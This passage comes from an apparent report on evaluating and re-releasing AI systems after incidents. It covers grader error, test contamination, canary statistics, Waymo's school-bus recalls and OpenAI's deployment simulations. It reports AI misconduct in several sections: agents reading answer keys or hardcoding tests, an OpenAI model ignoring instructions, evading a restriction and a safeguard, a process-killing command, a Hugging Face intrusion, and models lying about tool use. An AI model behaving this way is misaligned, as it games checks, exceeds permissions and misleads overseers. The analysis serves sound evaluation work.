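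Those figures assume a perfect grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an example of a grader that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. A system that was always wrong would score 30% with that grader. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which investigators can use to count affected traces, also corrects scores like these.

Grader errors also increase the number of runs needed. If the grader misses 20% of real failures and wrongly fails 5% of good answers, true failure rates of 12% and 2% appear as 14% and 6.5%. Detecting this smaller gap takes about 280 runs of each version instead of 110.

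The problem is worse if the grader treats the two versions differently. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, because the grader's error rates on one model's answers may not hold for another's. If the new version writes longer answers and the grader wrongly fails more of them, the new version will look worse even if its answers are just as good. People should therefore label answers from both versions.

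Software around the grader can fail too. Wahi's field report on his own company's systems, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), describes a program that rewrote a grader's instructions to bring its scores closer to reference ratings. One rewrite deleted the scoring rules. The grader then returned text without any scores, and the software silently filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. Since 3 was close to the average rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program kept the rewrite. Feeding the grader a few answers known to be terrible would have exposed this.

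### Contamination and held-out tests

Incident cases stop being good evidence that a fix works once developers have used them to build it. If a developer keeps adjusting the prompt until the agent passes all 110 variants, the result shows only that the agent can pass those variants. Training on the cases has the same effect, and can happen by accident if a later model learns from public accounts of the incident. Agents can also find the answers themselves. Wahi reports agents that scored 100% by reading stored answer keys when their true rate was 68%. Anthropic saw Claude gain an advantage on some internal tests by looking at the history of earlier trials.

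*AgentSWE* (2026) compared scores on visible and hidden test cases for agents that AI coding agents had built or improved. In its optimisation tasks, the improved agents gained 13.1 points on the cases the coding agents could see but only 1.8 on hidden cases from the same pool. In another set of tasks, 11 finished agents scored at least 90 on the visible cases and averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. One of them had its two visible cases written directly into its code.

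The remedy is a held-out set of test cases that the people building the fix never see. For the shop, other staff would write these cases from a short statement of the diagnosis ("the suite assumed that the agent's documents were up to date"), without seeing the trace or the fix. This tests whether the diagnosis was right as well as whether the fix works.

If each held-out case takes half an hour to write and another half hour for someone else to check, a set of 110 cases takes 110 hours. Once the developers have read the set's failures and changed the system in response, it has become another development set. Reporting only an overall pass or fail allows more reuse, but each further attempt gives a bad system another chance to pass. At 90% power, a system as bad as the faulty version has a 10% chance of passing. Over five such attempts, the chance of at least one pass would be 41% if the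 attempts were independent. A team that expects several attempts needs several sets, or at least a rule for how often it may use one.

A worse score on the held-out set can have causes other than overfitting to the incident. *OWE-Bench* (2026) lists several, including harder hidden cases, different scoring and chance, and compares the gap between the two scores with the gap for a fixed reference design. Developers can use the last good version as their reference. Suppose the repaired system fails 1% of the incident cases and 6% of the held-out ones, while the last good version fails 2% and 3%. The held-out cases seem to be about one point harder, which leaves four points of the repaired system's five-point gap unexplained.

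### Whether the gains carry over

Research on agents that learn from their own failures suggests that such repairs may not generalise. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents write down lessons from tasks they had failed. The lessons helped on some of the same tasks but seldom on new ones. Wrong diagnoses only partly explained this. Even when the researchers kept only the lessons that people had checked, agents in four of five set-ups did no better on new tasks than they did with no lessons. The checked lessons were correct but too specific to the original tasks. Agents that learned from successful runs improved more on new tasks.

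*Harness-R1* (2026) reported better results with a system trained to repair the software around an agent. Its repairs raised success on 1,270 unseen tasks by 8.9 percentage points, and the gain appeared in all three repetitions of the experiment. This training may be one reason for the difference, since Zhao and colleagues left their models unchanged. A lack of feedback probably explains less of it, because Zhao and colleagues' agents made only limited gains on new tasks when told whether they had succeeded.

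None of this research follows human developers repairing a test suite after an incident. It does show that a real improvement on the failed cases may not carry over to new cases, so developers have to measure performance on those separately.

### The objection that suites only grow

If every incident adds tests and nobody removes any, tests for old failures will eventually outnumber the rest. Ten incidents with 110 variants each would add 1,100 tests, more than the 1,000 inputs the shop began with. The suite would take longer to run, and its overall score would reflect past failures more than what customers ask for now. Developers might also focus on preventing repeats of old failures and neglect new kinds.

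One option is to retire tests. A test can go when the feature it covers no longer exists, or when the rest of the suite catches every deliberately introduced fault that it catches. Passing for a year is a poor reason by itself, because regression tests are meant to reveal when something that used to work has broken, and Anthropic expects them to pass nearly 100% of the time. Retiring a test also risks removing something that is still needed, as Anthropic's engineers did when they removed a workaround they thought was no longer needed and exposed the compiler bug behind it. It makes sense to keep tests of the exact incidents, which cost almost nothing to replay from recordings, and to retire variants that need new model runs.

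Another reply is to weight the results by how common each kind of request is in production:

overall failure rate = sum over groups of (share of production × failure rate in the group)

Suppose incident cases make up 40% of the suite but only 1% of real requests, and the system fails 10% of incident cases and 2% of everything else. The unweighted failure rate is 5.2%. Weighting the cases by their share of real requests gives about 2.1%, which is much closer to what customers experience.

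Weighting is appropriate for estimating a rate, but developers should not use it to decide whether a rare, serious failure blocks a release. A fault that sends one customer's payment details to another would barely change a weighted average. Developers should set separate limits for such failures and exclude them from the average.

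## Requalifying the system before re-release

Requalification is the process of gathering evidence and deciding whether a withdrawn system is fit to release again. It takes more than showing that a patch works. In the kettle case, the shop could rebuild the search index and confirm that its agent now accepts the 45-day-old kettle, but that would show only that one fault was gone. The shop still wouldn't know whether the agent now accepts returns it should refuse, whether anyone would notice the next failed index update, or how fast staff could switch the agent off. The repaired system is also a new version that no customer has used.

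### What the decision needs

| Condition | Evidence for it | How the evidence can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| The cause is gone | Replays from the earliest causal failure go wrong with the faulty system and right with the repaired one | The replay lacks the original conditions, so the faulty system passes too |
| The fix generalises | The repaired system passes the held-out tests | The people who built the fix had seen the cases |
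| Nothing else got worse | It does as well as the last good version on a representative sample | There were too few runs to reveal a difference |
| Monitoring can see this failure | The monitor flags known examples of it | The monitor tracks error codes or clicks, which the failure doesn't change |
| Rollback works | Staff have practised it and timed it | The older version no longer works with current data |
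| The stopping rule is in writing | Numbers, dates and a named person, fixed before the canary starts | The team picks the limit after seeing the results |
| The decision is independent | Someone who did not build the fix can refuse the release | That person answers to whoever set the launch date |

Developers often claim to meet the third condition on weak evidence. With the same one-sided test as for the repaired suite, a team needs about 4,200 runs of each version for a 90% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 2% to 3%. Finding "no significant difference" after only 200 runs of each is very little evidence against such a rise.

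If the monitor flags 40 of 50 known failures, its sensitivity is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 89%. This uncertainty affects how large the canary has to be.

A faster rollback reduces the harm a bad canary does. If the canary gets 5% of a service's 10 million daily requests and fails on 1 in 5,000, it produces about 100 failures a day. A rollback that takes 24 hours, as GPT-4o's did, allows up to 100 more failures after someone decides to roll back, while a ten-minute rollback allows about one.

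### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes how the company withdrew a model from internal use and later restored it. The model could work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI had announced two months earlier that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. A limited number of staff were using it under monitoring when it began to misbehave in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

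In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The contest's instructions were to post on GitHub, a public site for code, and the model followed those, getting past a restriction that should have kept it from reaching the site. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but pausing the model could not undo the disclosure, because other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cite it.

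In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve. When a safeguard blocked the model, it tried to get around it. OpenAI's controls checked one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable even though no one would have approved the whole sequence.

OpenAI paused access and made four changes. It built new evaluations from the incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, after finding that its models got worse at this as runs grew longer. It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, and it gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

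OpenAI then replayed a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited internal access, and by July 20, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This is the right sequence, but the published evidence is thin. OpenAI gave no counts, so "considerably more" could mean a rise from two in ten to five in ten, or to ten in ten. OpenAI notes in a footnote that replays may not reproduce the original misbehaviour, because the model's choices vary and the reconstructed environments are imperfect. A replay without the misbehaviour could therefore mean that the model had improved or that it happened to act differently that time. Running the same replays with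 the old safeguards would help distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI published no such comparison. The environments also came from known failures, so they are a poor guide to new ones.

Reviewers should also rate an action's severity by what it would have done if it had finished. One action rated "low-severity" was a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine. It did no harm because it timed out, though perhaps little would have been lost even if it had finished.

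"Several weeks" without a serious case is hard to interpret without the number of sessions. If staff had run 2,000 independent sessions and the monitor missed nothing, the rule of three would put the rate of serious cases below 0.15%. With 200 sessions, the bound would be 1.5%. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face during a separate evaluation about a week before the post. OpenAI doesn't mention the intrusion in the post, and it may have involved a different model, but it is a reason not to infer much from a few weeks without a serious case under one set of safeguards.

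OpenAI does not say who approved the return. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. The post does not mention that process or any outside reviewer, although OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face intrusion.

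This evidence may well be enough to restore access for a small group of employees, who already caught the problem once, but it would not justify a public release.

### How large a canary has to be

Suppose the shop decides that its agent may wrongly refuse no more than 1 in 5,000 valid returns. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 15,000 valid returns with no wrongful refusals, or 18,750 with none detected if the detector catches 80% of them (15,000 / 0.8).

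Those uses have to be relevant, independent and inspected, and each requirement can add a lot of work. If the shop is worried about purchases 31 to 60 days old, and these make up 25% of returns, it needs 60,000 returns to get 15,000 relevant ones. If each customer makes ten requests and the results for the same customer have a correlation of 0.5, it takes 82,500 uses to provide as much information as 15,000 independent ones. Checking 15,000 conversations at two minutes each takes a person 500 hours.

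A rule that allows no failures at all also turns away many good systems. The shop can instead allow one failure in a larger canary, provided that it decides this beforehand:

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 15,000 uses | Chance of at most one in 23,700 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 22% | 31% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 74% | 92% |

An agent whose failure rate is half the limit would still fail the stricter canary 78% of the time. To be fairly sure of passing, an agent needs a failure rate of about a tenth of the limit.

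The shop can't start with the first rule and switch to the second after seeing a failure. A team that plans for 15,000 uses, sees one failure and extends the test to 23,700 gives a bad agent two chances to pass. The chance of letting through an agent that fails 1 time in 5,000 then rises from 5% to 7.6%. A second extension, to 31,500 uses with two failures allowed, raises it to 9.4%.

### Looking at the results early

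Teams running a canary usually want to check the results before it ends. Early checks increase the chance of a false alarm if the team uses a statistical test designed for a single look at the end. Suppose the team compares the new version with the old one and raises an alarm if the difference is significant at the 5% level. If the versions are equally good, one look at the end gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Five evenly spaced looks give at least one false alarm about 14% of the time, and twenty looks about 25%.

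This happens because the measured difference moves up and down as results come in, even when there is no real difference. The fixed test's threshold accounts only for where the difference will be at the end. A team that stops the first time the difference crosses that threshold is reacting to its widest swing so far, and if the team keeps checking for long enough, the difference will eventually cross it.

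A sequential test has limits that allow for continuous looking. The classic one, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two hypotheses. Let *p*₀ be a failure rate the shop would be happy with, say 1 in 50,000, and *p*₁ one it would not accept, 1 in 5,000. After *k* failures in *n* uses, the likelihood ratio is

*R* = (*p*₁ / *p*₀)ᵏ × ((1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Each failure multiplies *R* by ten, and each clean use lowers it by about 0.018%. The shop withdraws the agent if *R* reaches 20 and widens the release if *R* falls to 1/20.

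If the agent is good, *R* behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games. The chance that the gambler ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the play lasts and however often anyone checks. The chance of withdrawing a good agent is therefore at most 5%. By the same argument applied to 1/*R*, so is the chance of widening a bad one. In numbers, the rule is:

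| Failures so far | Widen the release after | Withdraw if this failure comes within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,600 uses | – |
| 1 | 29,400 uses | – |
| 2 | 42,200 uses | 8,900 uses |
| 3 | 55,000 uses | 21,700 uses |

A sequential test, which allows a look at the results after every use, needs only about 1,600 more clean uses than the fixed test. If the detector catches 80% of failures, all of these numbers grow by a quarter. The sequential test can run for a long time if the true failure rate lies between the two hypothesized rates, so the stopping rule should set a maximum number of uses and specify what happens when the canary reaches it.

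These limits suit failures the shop can tolerate in small numbers. If even one case would be intolerable, such as sending one customer's payment details to another, the rule should be to stop at the first case.

### What a clean canary can miss

Some harm takes time to appear. A customer who is wrongly refused may wait three weeks before complaining, and a bad edit to a company's code may go unnoticed until the next release. A team that relies on complaints should count a use as clean only after that waiting period. If it decides earlier, when only half of the failures would have come to light, the detector's effective sensitivity falls by half. For an 80% detector, that means a drop to 40%, and the canary needs 37,500 uses.

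The people in a canary may also differ from other users. Employees and volunteers tend to be more skilled and more forgiving, and Anthropic's own staff missed the Claude Code bug partly because they were running different experiments from the public. The team should assign users at random and check that they include the group the system failed before. If that group makes up 1% of traffic, a canary of 15,000 uses with no failures includes only about 150 of the group's requests, so its failure rate could still be as high as about 2%. Including more people from the group would give a better estimate, but it would also expose more of them to the risk.

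Other faults appear only at full scale. Traffic at 1% may never fill the caches, produce the batch sizes or trigger the load balancing that cause trouble at 100%. Engineers can reproduce some of this by sending the canary's traffic to so few servers that each is as busy as it would be in full production. They can't reproduce the load on shared resources this way, such as a database that every copy of an agent writes to. They can limit the damage from full-scale faults by widening the release in steps, perhaps from 1% to 5%, 25% and then everyone, with a new count at each step.

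### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis offer the best-documented recent example of a repair followed by more failures that looked the same. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

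Waymo's engineers identified this in October. After what the company calls "successful validation", it installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. In December it filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles, which required no further work because they already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 related citations, the last on November 14, and no collisions. The cars stayed in service throughout, so this was not a full requalification. The release also changed other aspects of how the cars behave around stopped buses, which makes it harder to tell what effect each change had.

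The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during pick-up and drop-off times. On November 24, the head of defect investigations at the road-safety regulator NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply, and noted 19 incidents in the district's letter (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined. It believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

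The passings continued, and by mid-January the district had counted 24, five more than about seven weeks earlier, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. If three of those weeks were holidays, about six more would have been expected at the pace since August. The Austin figures therefore show no clear improvement, though the numbers are too small to rule one out.

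NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, describes one of these events. On January 12, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

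In this case a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer and the car acted on it, whereas in the recall the software itself judged that the car was in the way. Waymo's patch could have worked as intended and still not prevented this, because whether a car passes a school bus depends on the remote assistants as well as the software. Tests that checked only whether the car still moved off to avoid blocking a bus would have missed it. The investigators have not determined the probable cause, which might be the assistant's answer, the way the question reached the assistant, or the fact that the car had to ask at all.

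Some of the earliest incidents may also have had another cause. The district's videos go back to the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. That was about a month before the faulty release reached most of the fleet. The district found the incidents only when news of a similar one in Atlanta prompted it to review its bus camera footage. None of its bus drivers had reported one. Waymo had spotted some incidents through its own monitoring, but without the bus cameras the public would have had only the company's count.

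In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report. The total number of incidents is confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, and opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

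The fact that most incidents came after the fix is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because that period is much longer than the one before. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the eight months of school that followed. Then 60% came after the fix, but the monthly rate fell from 10 to under 4. To compare the periods properly, investigators need to know how many buses the cars encountered in each, and NHTSA asked Waymo for these counts in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

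Waymo's reply to the query has a similar weakness. In a statement reported in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the company said it had received no citations since March. A violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it and the police act, and the months since March include the summer holidays.

The documents show that Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses after the fix, and that at least one did so in a different way. They do not show whether the original fault remained or whether it happened less often.

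Waymo handled a later problem more cautiously. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove into closed freeway construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place, including better awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars entered construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. This time Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had identified and dealt with the root causes. Requalification calls for this second condition, which was much harder to meet than the first. Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and returning to freeways on June 25. The report does not describe how Waymo tested the fix.

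### Returning quickly or waiting

A withdrawn system may have been doing more good than harm, and every day it is away, the people who relied on it go without it or use something that may be worse. Human drivers commit most of the thousands of stop-arm violations in Austin, according to School Bus Fleet, and on January 12 five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo car. Waymo's safety chief told CBS News that its cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses a week, and do so more safely than people. If that is true, taking the cars off the road could put more children at risk. To show that it is true, the company would have to compare violations per encounter for its own cars and for human drivers on the same streets.

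Developers can also learn only so much by delaying release. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, and its experience with a long-horizon model supports this. Another month of the same tests would probably have found nothing, while limited use revealed the problem. This is a good argument for a small, closely watched release, but not for returning to everyone at once, because a wide release would reveal the same faults and do much more harm.

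The case for delay is strongest when harm is irreversible or falls on people who never agreed to the risk. An employee who tries an experimental model can stop using it, but a child getting off a bus has no say in which cars are nearby. It also takes many encounters to confirm that violations are rare. If Waymo's fleet meets 3,000 stopped buses a week, showing a violation rate below 1 in 5,000 takes five weeks with the whole fleet, or almost a year with a tenth of it. At exactly that rate, 15,000 encounters would include about three violations, so a canary release large enough to confirm the rate could itself hurt someone.

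Developers can often avoid that choice by re-releasing the system in stages that limit the possible harm as well as the traffic. Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars during school-bus hours and counted how often the drivers had to brake. The shop could let its agent approve returns but send every refusal to a person. In August 2026 OpenAI took a similar approach to training, keeping its largest planned run on hold while it trained smaller models to check its safeguards.

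The Austin school district's request was a form of staged return, since it applied only to the hours when children were boarding and leaving buses. Waymo would have lost a few hours of business on school days. The district had the better argument, because Waymo had just repaired the fault and had published no failure rate for the repaired cars.

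## Whether the revised tests predict what the canary shows

Developers can use a canary to check the test suite as well as the system. If they record beforehand how often they expect each failure to occur, they can find out whether the repaired suite predicts failures in production better than the old one did.

Predictive validity is how well a test suite's results, fixed in advance, predict what developers later measure in production. The idea comes from psychological and educational testing, where anyone who uses a test score has to justify what they infer from it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the same standard to machine learning, treating models as the test takers. According to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), developers rarely compare benchmarks with the real outcomes that the benchmarks are supposed to represent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)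 concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) defines predictive validity for AI agents as the correlation between their ranking on the tests and their ranking on new tasks. That suits a buyer choosing between agents, but a team deciding on a re-release also needs accurate failure rates. A suite can rank two versions correctly and still underestimate both failure rates by a factor of ten.

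### Fixing the forecast in advance

Suppose the shop's repaired returns agent can fail by refusing a valid return, refunding the wrong amount, or promising a refund it never issues. Before the canary, the shop runs the revised suite's representative sample and records a forecast rate for each failure, with a range. It also saves the grader (the model, its instructions and any thresholds), the measurement dates and the scoring formula. Someone outside the team should keep a copy so nobody can adjust the forecast later.

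After the canary, the shop applies the same grader to the real conversations and scores three things:

- **Direction.** Did each failure become more or less common than in the last good version, as the suite forecast?
- **Size.** How far was the forecast rate from the measured rate?
- **Omissions.** Did the canary reveal a kind of failure that nobody had listed? This takes a separate search, because the graders look only for listed failures.

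A convenient measure of a forecast's error is the larger of forecast / measured and measured / forecast. If the measured rate is 10, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of 2.

The shop should score two other forecasts in the same way. One comes from running the old suite on the repaired agent, and shows whether the repair to the suite helped. The other assumes that each failure will be as common as it was in the last good version. This "no change" forecast requires no new tests, so a suite that can't beat it has added little as a forecasting tool.

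| Failures per 100,000 uses | No change | Old suite | Revised suite | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid return refused | 8 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Wrong amount refunded | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Promised refund never issued | 15 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Median error | 1.25× | 2× | 1.25× | |
| Largest error | 4× | 3× | 2× | |

The revised suite lowered the median error from 2× to 1.25× and forecast the rise in refused returns, where the old suite had forecast a fall. But simply forecasting "no change" gives the same median error as the revised suite. The revised suite does clearly better only on refunds that the agent never issued, and even there it forecast half the real rate. If the shop had set a limit of 40 per 100,000 for that failure, the suite would have cleared a version that exceeded it. Developers should report the largest error along with the median, and say which errors were underestimates.

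### How much traffic the comparison needs

Measuring the canary's rates in the table would take a lot of traffic. In a canary of 10,000 uses, a failure with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 will occur once on average, and there is a 37% chance that it won't occur at all.

A count of zero also makes the error impossible to calculate, since it requires dividing by zero. A common remedy, called Jeffreys smoothing, estimates the rate from *k* failures in *n* uses as

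(*k* + ½) / (*n* + 1)

One customer's refused return in 10,000 uses can change which suite looks more accurate. With no refused returns, the estimate is about 5 per 100,000, which matches the old suite's forecast of 5, while the revised suite's forecast of 12 is too high by a factor of 2.4. With one refused return, the estimate is about 15, so the old suite's forecast is too low by a factor of 3 and the revised suite's by a factor of only 1.25.

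The likelihood ratio used in the stopping rule can also compare two forecasts. If the true rate is 10, it takes about 170,000 uses, on average, for the evidence to favour a forecast of 12 over a forecast of 5 by 20 to 1. Refunds that the agent never issued need only about 21,000 uses, because that failure is more common. Wrong refund amounts, where the forecasts were 4 and 5, would need 2.6 million. The shop can keep scoring the forecasts as it widens the release, but it will usually have to decide on re-release before it knows which suite was better.

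### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues test such forecasts in detail. They take real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then grades the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, GPT-5 Thinking grades real conversations with the new model in the same way.

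The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims about using tools. The "production" rates cover only conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they exclude business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files.

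The team made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts when the results of those releases already existed, so only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team registered a first set for GPT-5.4 on March 6, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered the main forecasts on April 20, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the measured results until April 21.

#### Direction

The researchers compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI already used in its launch decisions. This comparison covered nine kinds of prohibited content. Across the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the measured rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5:

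| Large changes with the direction right | Simulation | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (looking back) | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| GPT-5.4 (blind) | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Total | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |

A forum post about the study, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, presents the 92% (12 of 13) as a result for GPT-5.4. But most of those cases came from the earlier releases, and a coin toss would get four out of four right about 6% of the time. Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts were ties on extremism, where those tests found no failures in any version. It is fair to count these ties as misses, because a test that never finds a failure can't predict a change.

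Williams and colleagues predicted whether a rate would rise or fall by comparing the new model's simulated rate with the old model's. This cancels any error that affects both simulations equally. The shop could do the same by running the last good version through its revised suite.

#### Size

Across 60 forecasts for the three releases, predicted and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as 1.5×. Four of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how much the accuracy varied:

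| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation forecast the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly. It did worst on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. It forecast a steep fall, but the rate more than tripled, so the forecast was wrong by a factor of 21.

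The simulation did not beat "no change". It was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66, so a method with no advantage would do at least this well about 66% of the time). The correlation of 0.91 is weak evidence of an advantage, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every version, and almost any sensible forecast will therefore correlate with the results. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give correlations of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for "no change". The median error is about 1.5× for both.

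The result depends heavily on a few common behaviours, because the registered scoring formula gives them the most weight. The simulation would have come out ahead if fabricated facts had been excluded from the scoring. Excluding them after seeing the results would be cheating, but the change in outcome shows how fragile the comparison is. A mistyped number also shows this. The registered GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts was 74 instead of 267.7, which made "no change" look worse than it was. Correcting the rate raised *p* from 0.20 to 0.66.

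Before a release, a developer has only the forecasts, so it is fairer to start with those. Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by at least 1.5×. The real rate moved in the forecast direction in five of them, so a developer who treated every large forecast change as real would have been misled by the other three. Williams and colleagues instead stress that the simulation beat a forecast of "no change" on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5×. Those are the changes a developer most needs to forecast, but they can be identified only after the release, and selecting them keeps only the cases in which "no change" was badly wrong.

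The advantage over the difficult prompts is clearer but also uncertain. The simulation's rates were closer to the observed rates on six of the nine behaviours. The *p*-value was 0.13 for the forecasts registered before the release, 0.006 for the improved ones, and 0.047 after the researchers corrected an error that had put the difficult prompts at a disadvantage. They do not treat the corrected result as confirmatory because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

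#### Failures nobody had forecast

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later found it with an automated search over the simulated replies, so OpenAI could have discovered it before that release by running the same search. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour, and the search was run after the fact. The same simulation also badly underestimated how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4, so finding a failure in simulation does not mean the simulation will predict its rate accurately.

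For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. This conclusion depends on their untested assumption that the search would find any new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

### Where the forecast errors came from

A simulated forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the production environment or because people have different conversations with the new model. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by having the model continue its own real conversations in simulation. Any difference from production then had to come from the environment. They compared these results with the original forecast, in which GPT-5.4 had continued GPT-5.2's conversations, to measure the effect of the conversation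 mix.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. The researchers suspect they caused most of the problem by generating replies with different software from the production system's, which they have since corrected. If they are right, later forecasts should improve, but the researchers have not published a new blind test to confirm this.

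This helps developers, who control their test environment but not what their users ask. The conversation mix may still matter more after a bigger change to the model. All four models belonged to the same series, and the researchers warn against assuming the forecasts would hold for a new model with very different capabilities.

#### Whether the model recognises the simulation

A forecast can also fail because the model behaves better when it recognises a test. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests. Reasoning about how someone might be grading or overseeing the model appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of simulated ones, and between 0.84% and 76% of conventional tests.

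Simulated conversations therefore look much more like real ones than conventional tests do. The slightly lower rates in the simulation could be due to chance or to something missing from it. One forum commenter suggests that models tend to suspect a test when tools return errors, and such errors may be less common in the simulation. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in this experiment, so the results don't show whether a new model would notice that another model had written the earlier replies.

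#### Agents that use tools

An unreleased agent can't safely act on live systems, so its tools have to be simulated. The researchers had a second model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to some outside services.

A third model then judged which ending of each session was real and which was simulated. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no extra information, and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator had all of it. When GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions, the simulated misbehaviour rates were also close to the real ones. These results support the realism of the tool simulation, but they don't yet show that it can predict a new model's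 behaviour, because the paper forecasts rates for GPT-5.5 without giving later measurements to compare them with.

The original sessions of the shop's agent would contain search results with the old return policy ranked first. A simulator that reused those results would reproduce the stale index.

#### A version for outsiders

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for OpenAI's recent data. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave more were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but far from dependable.

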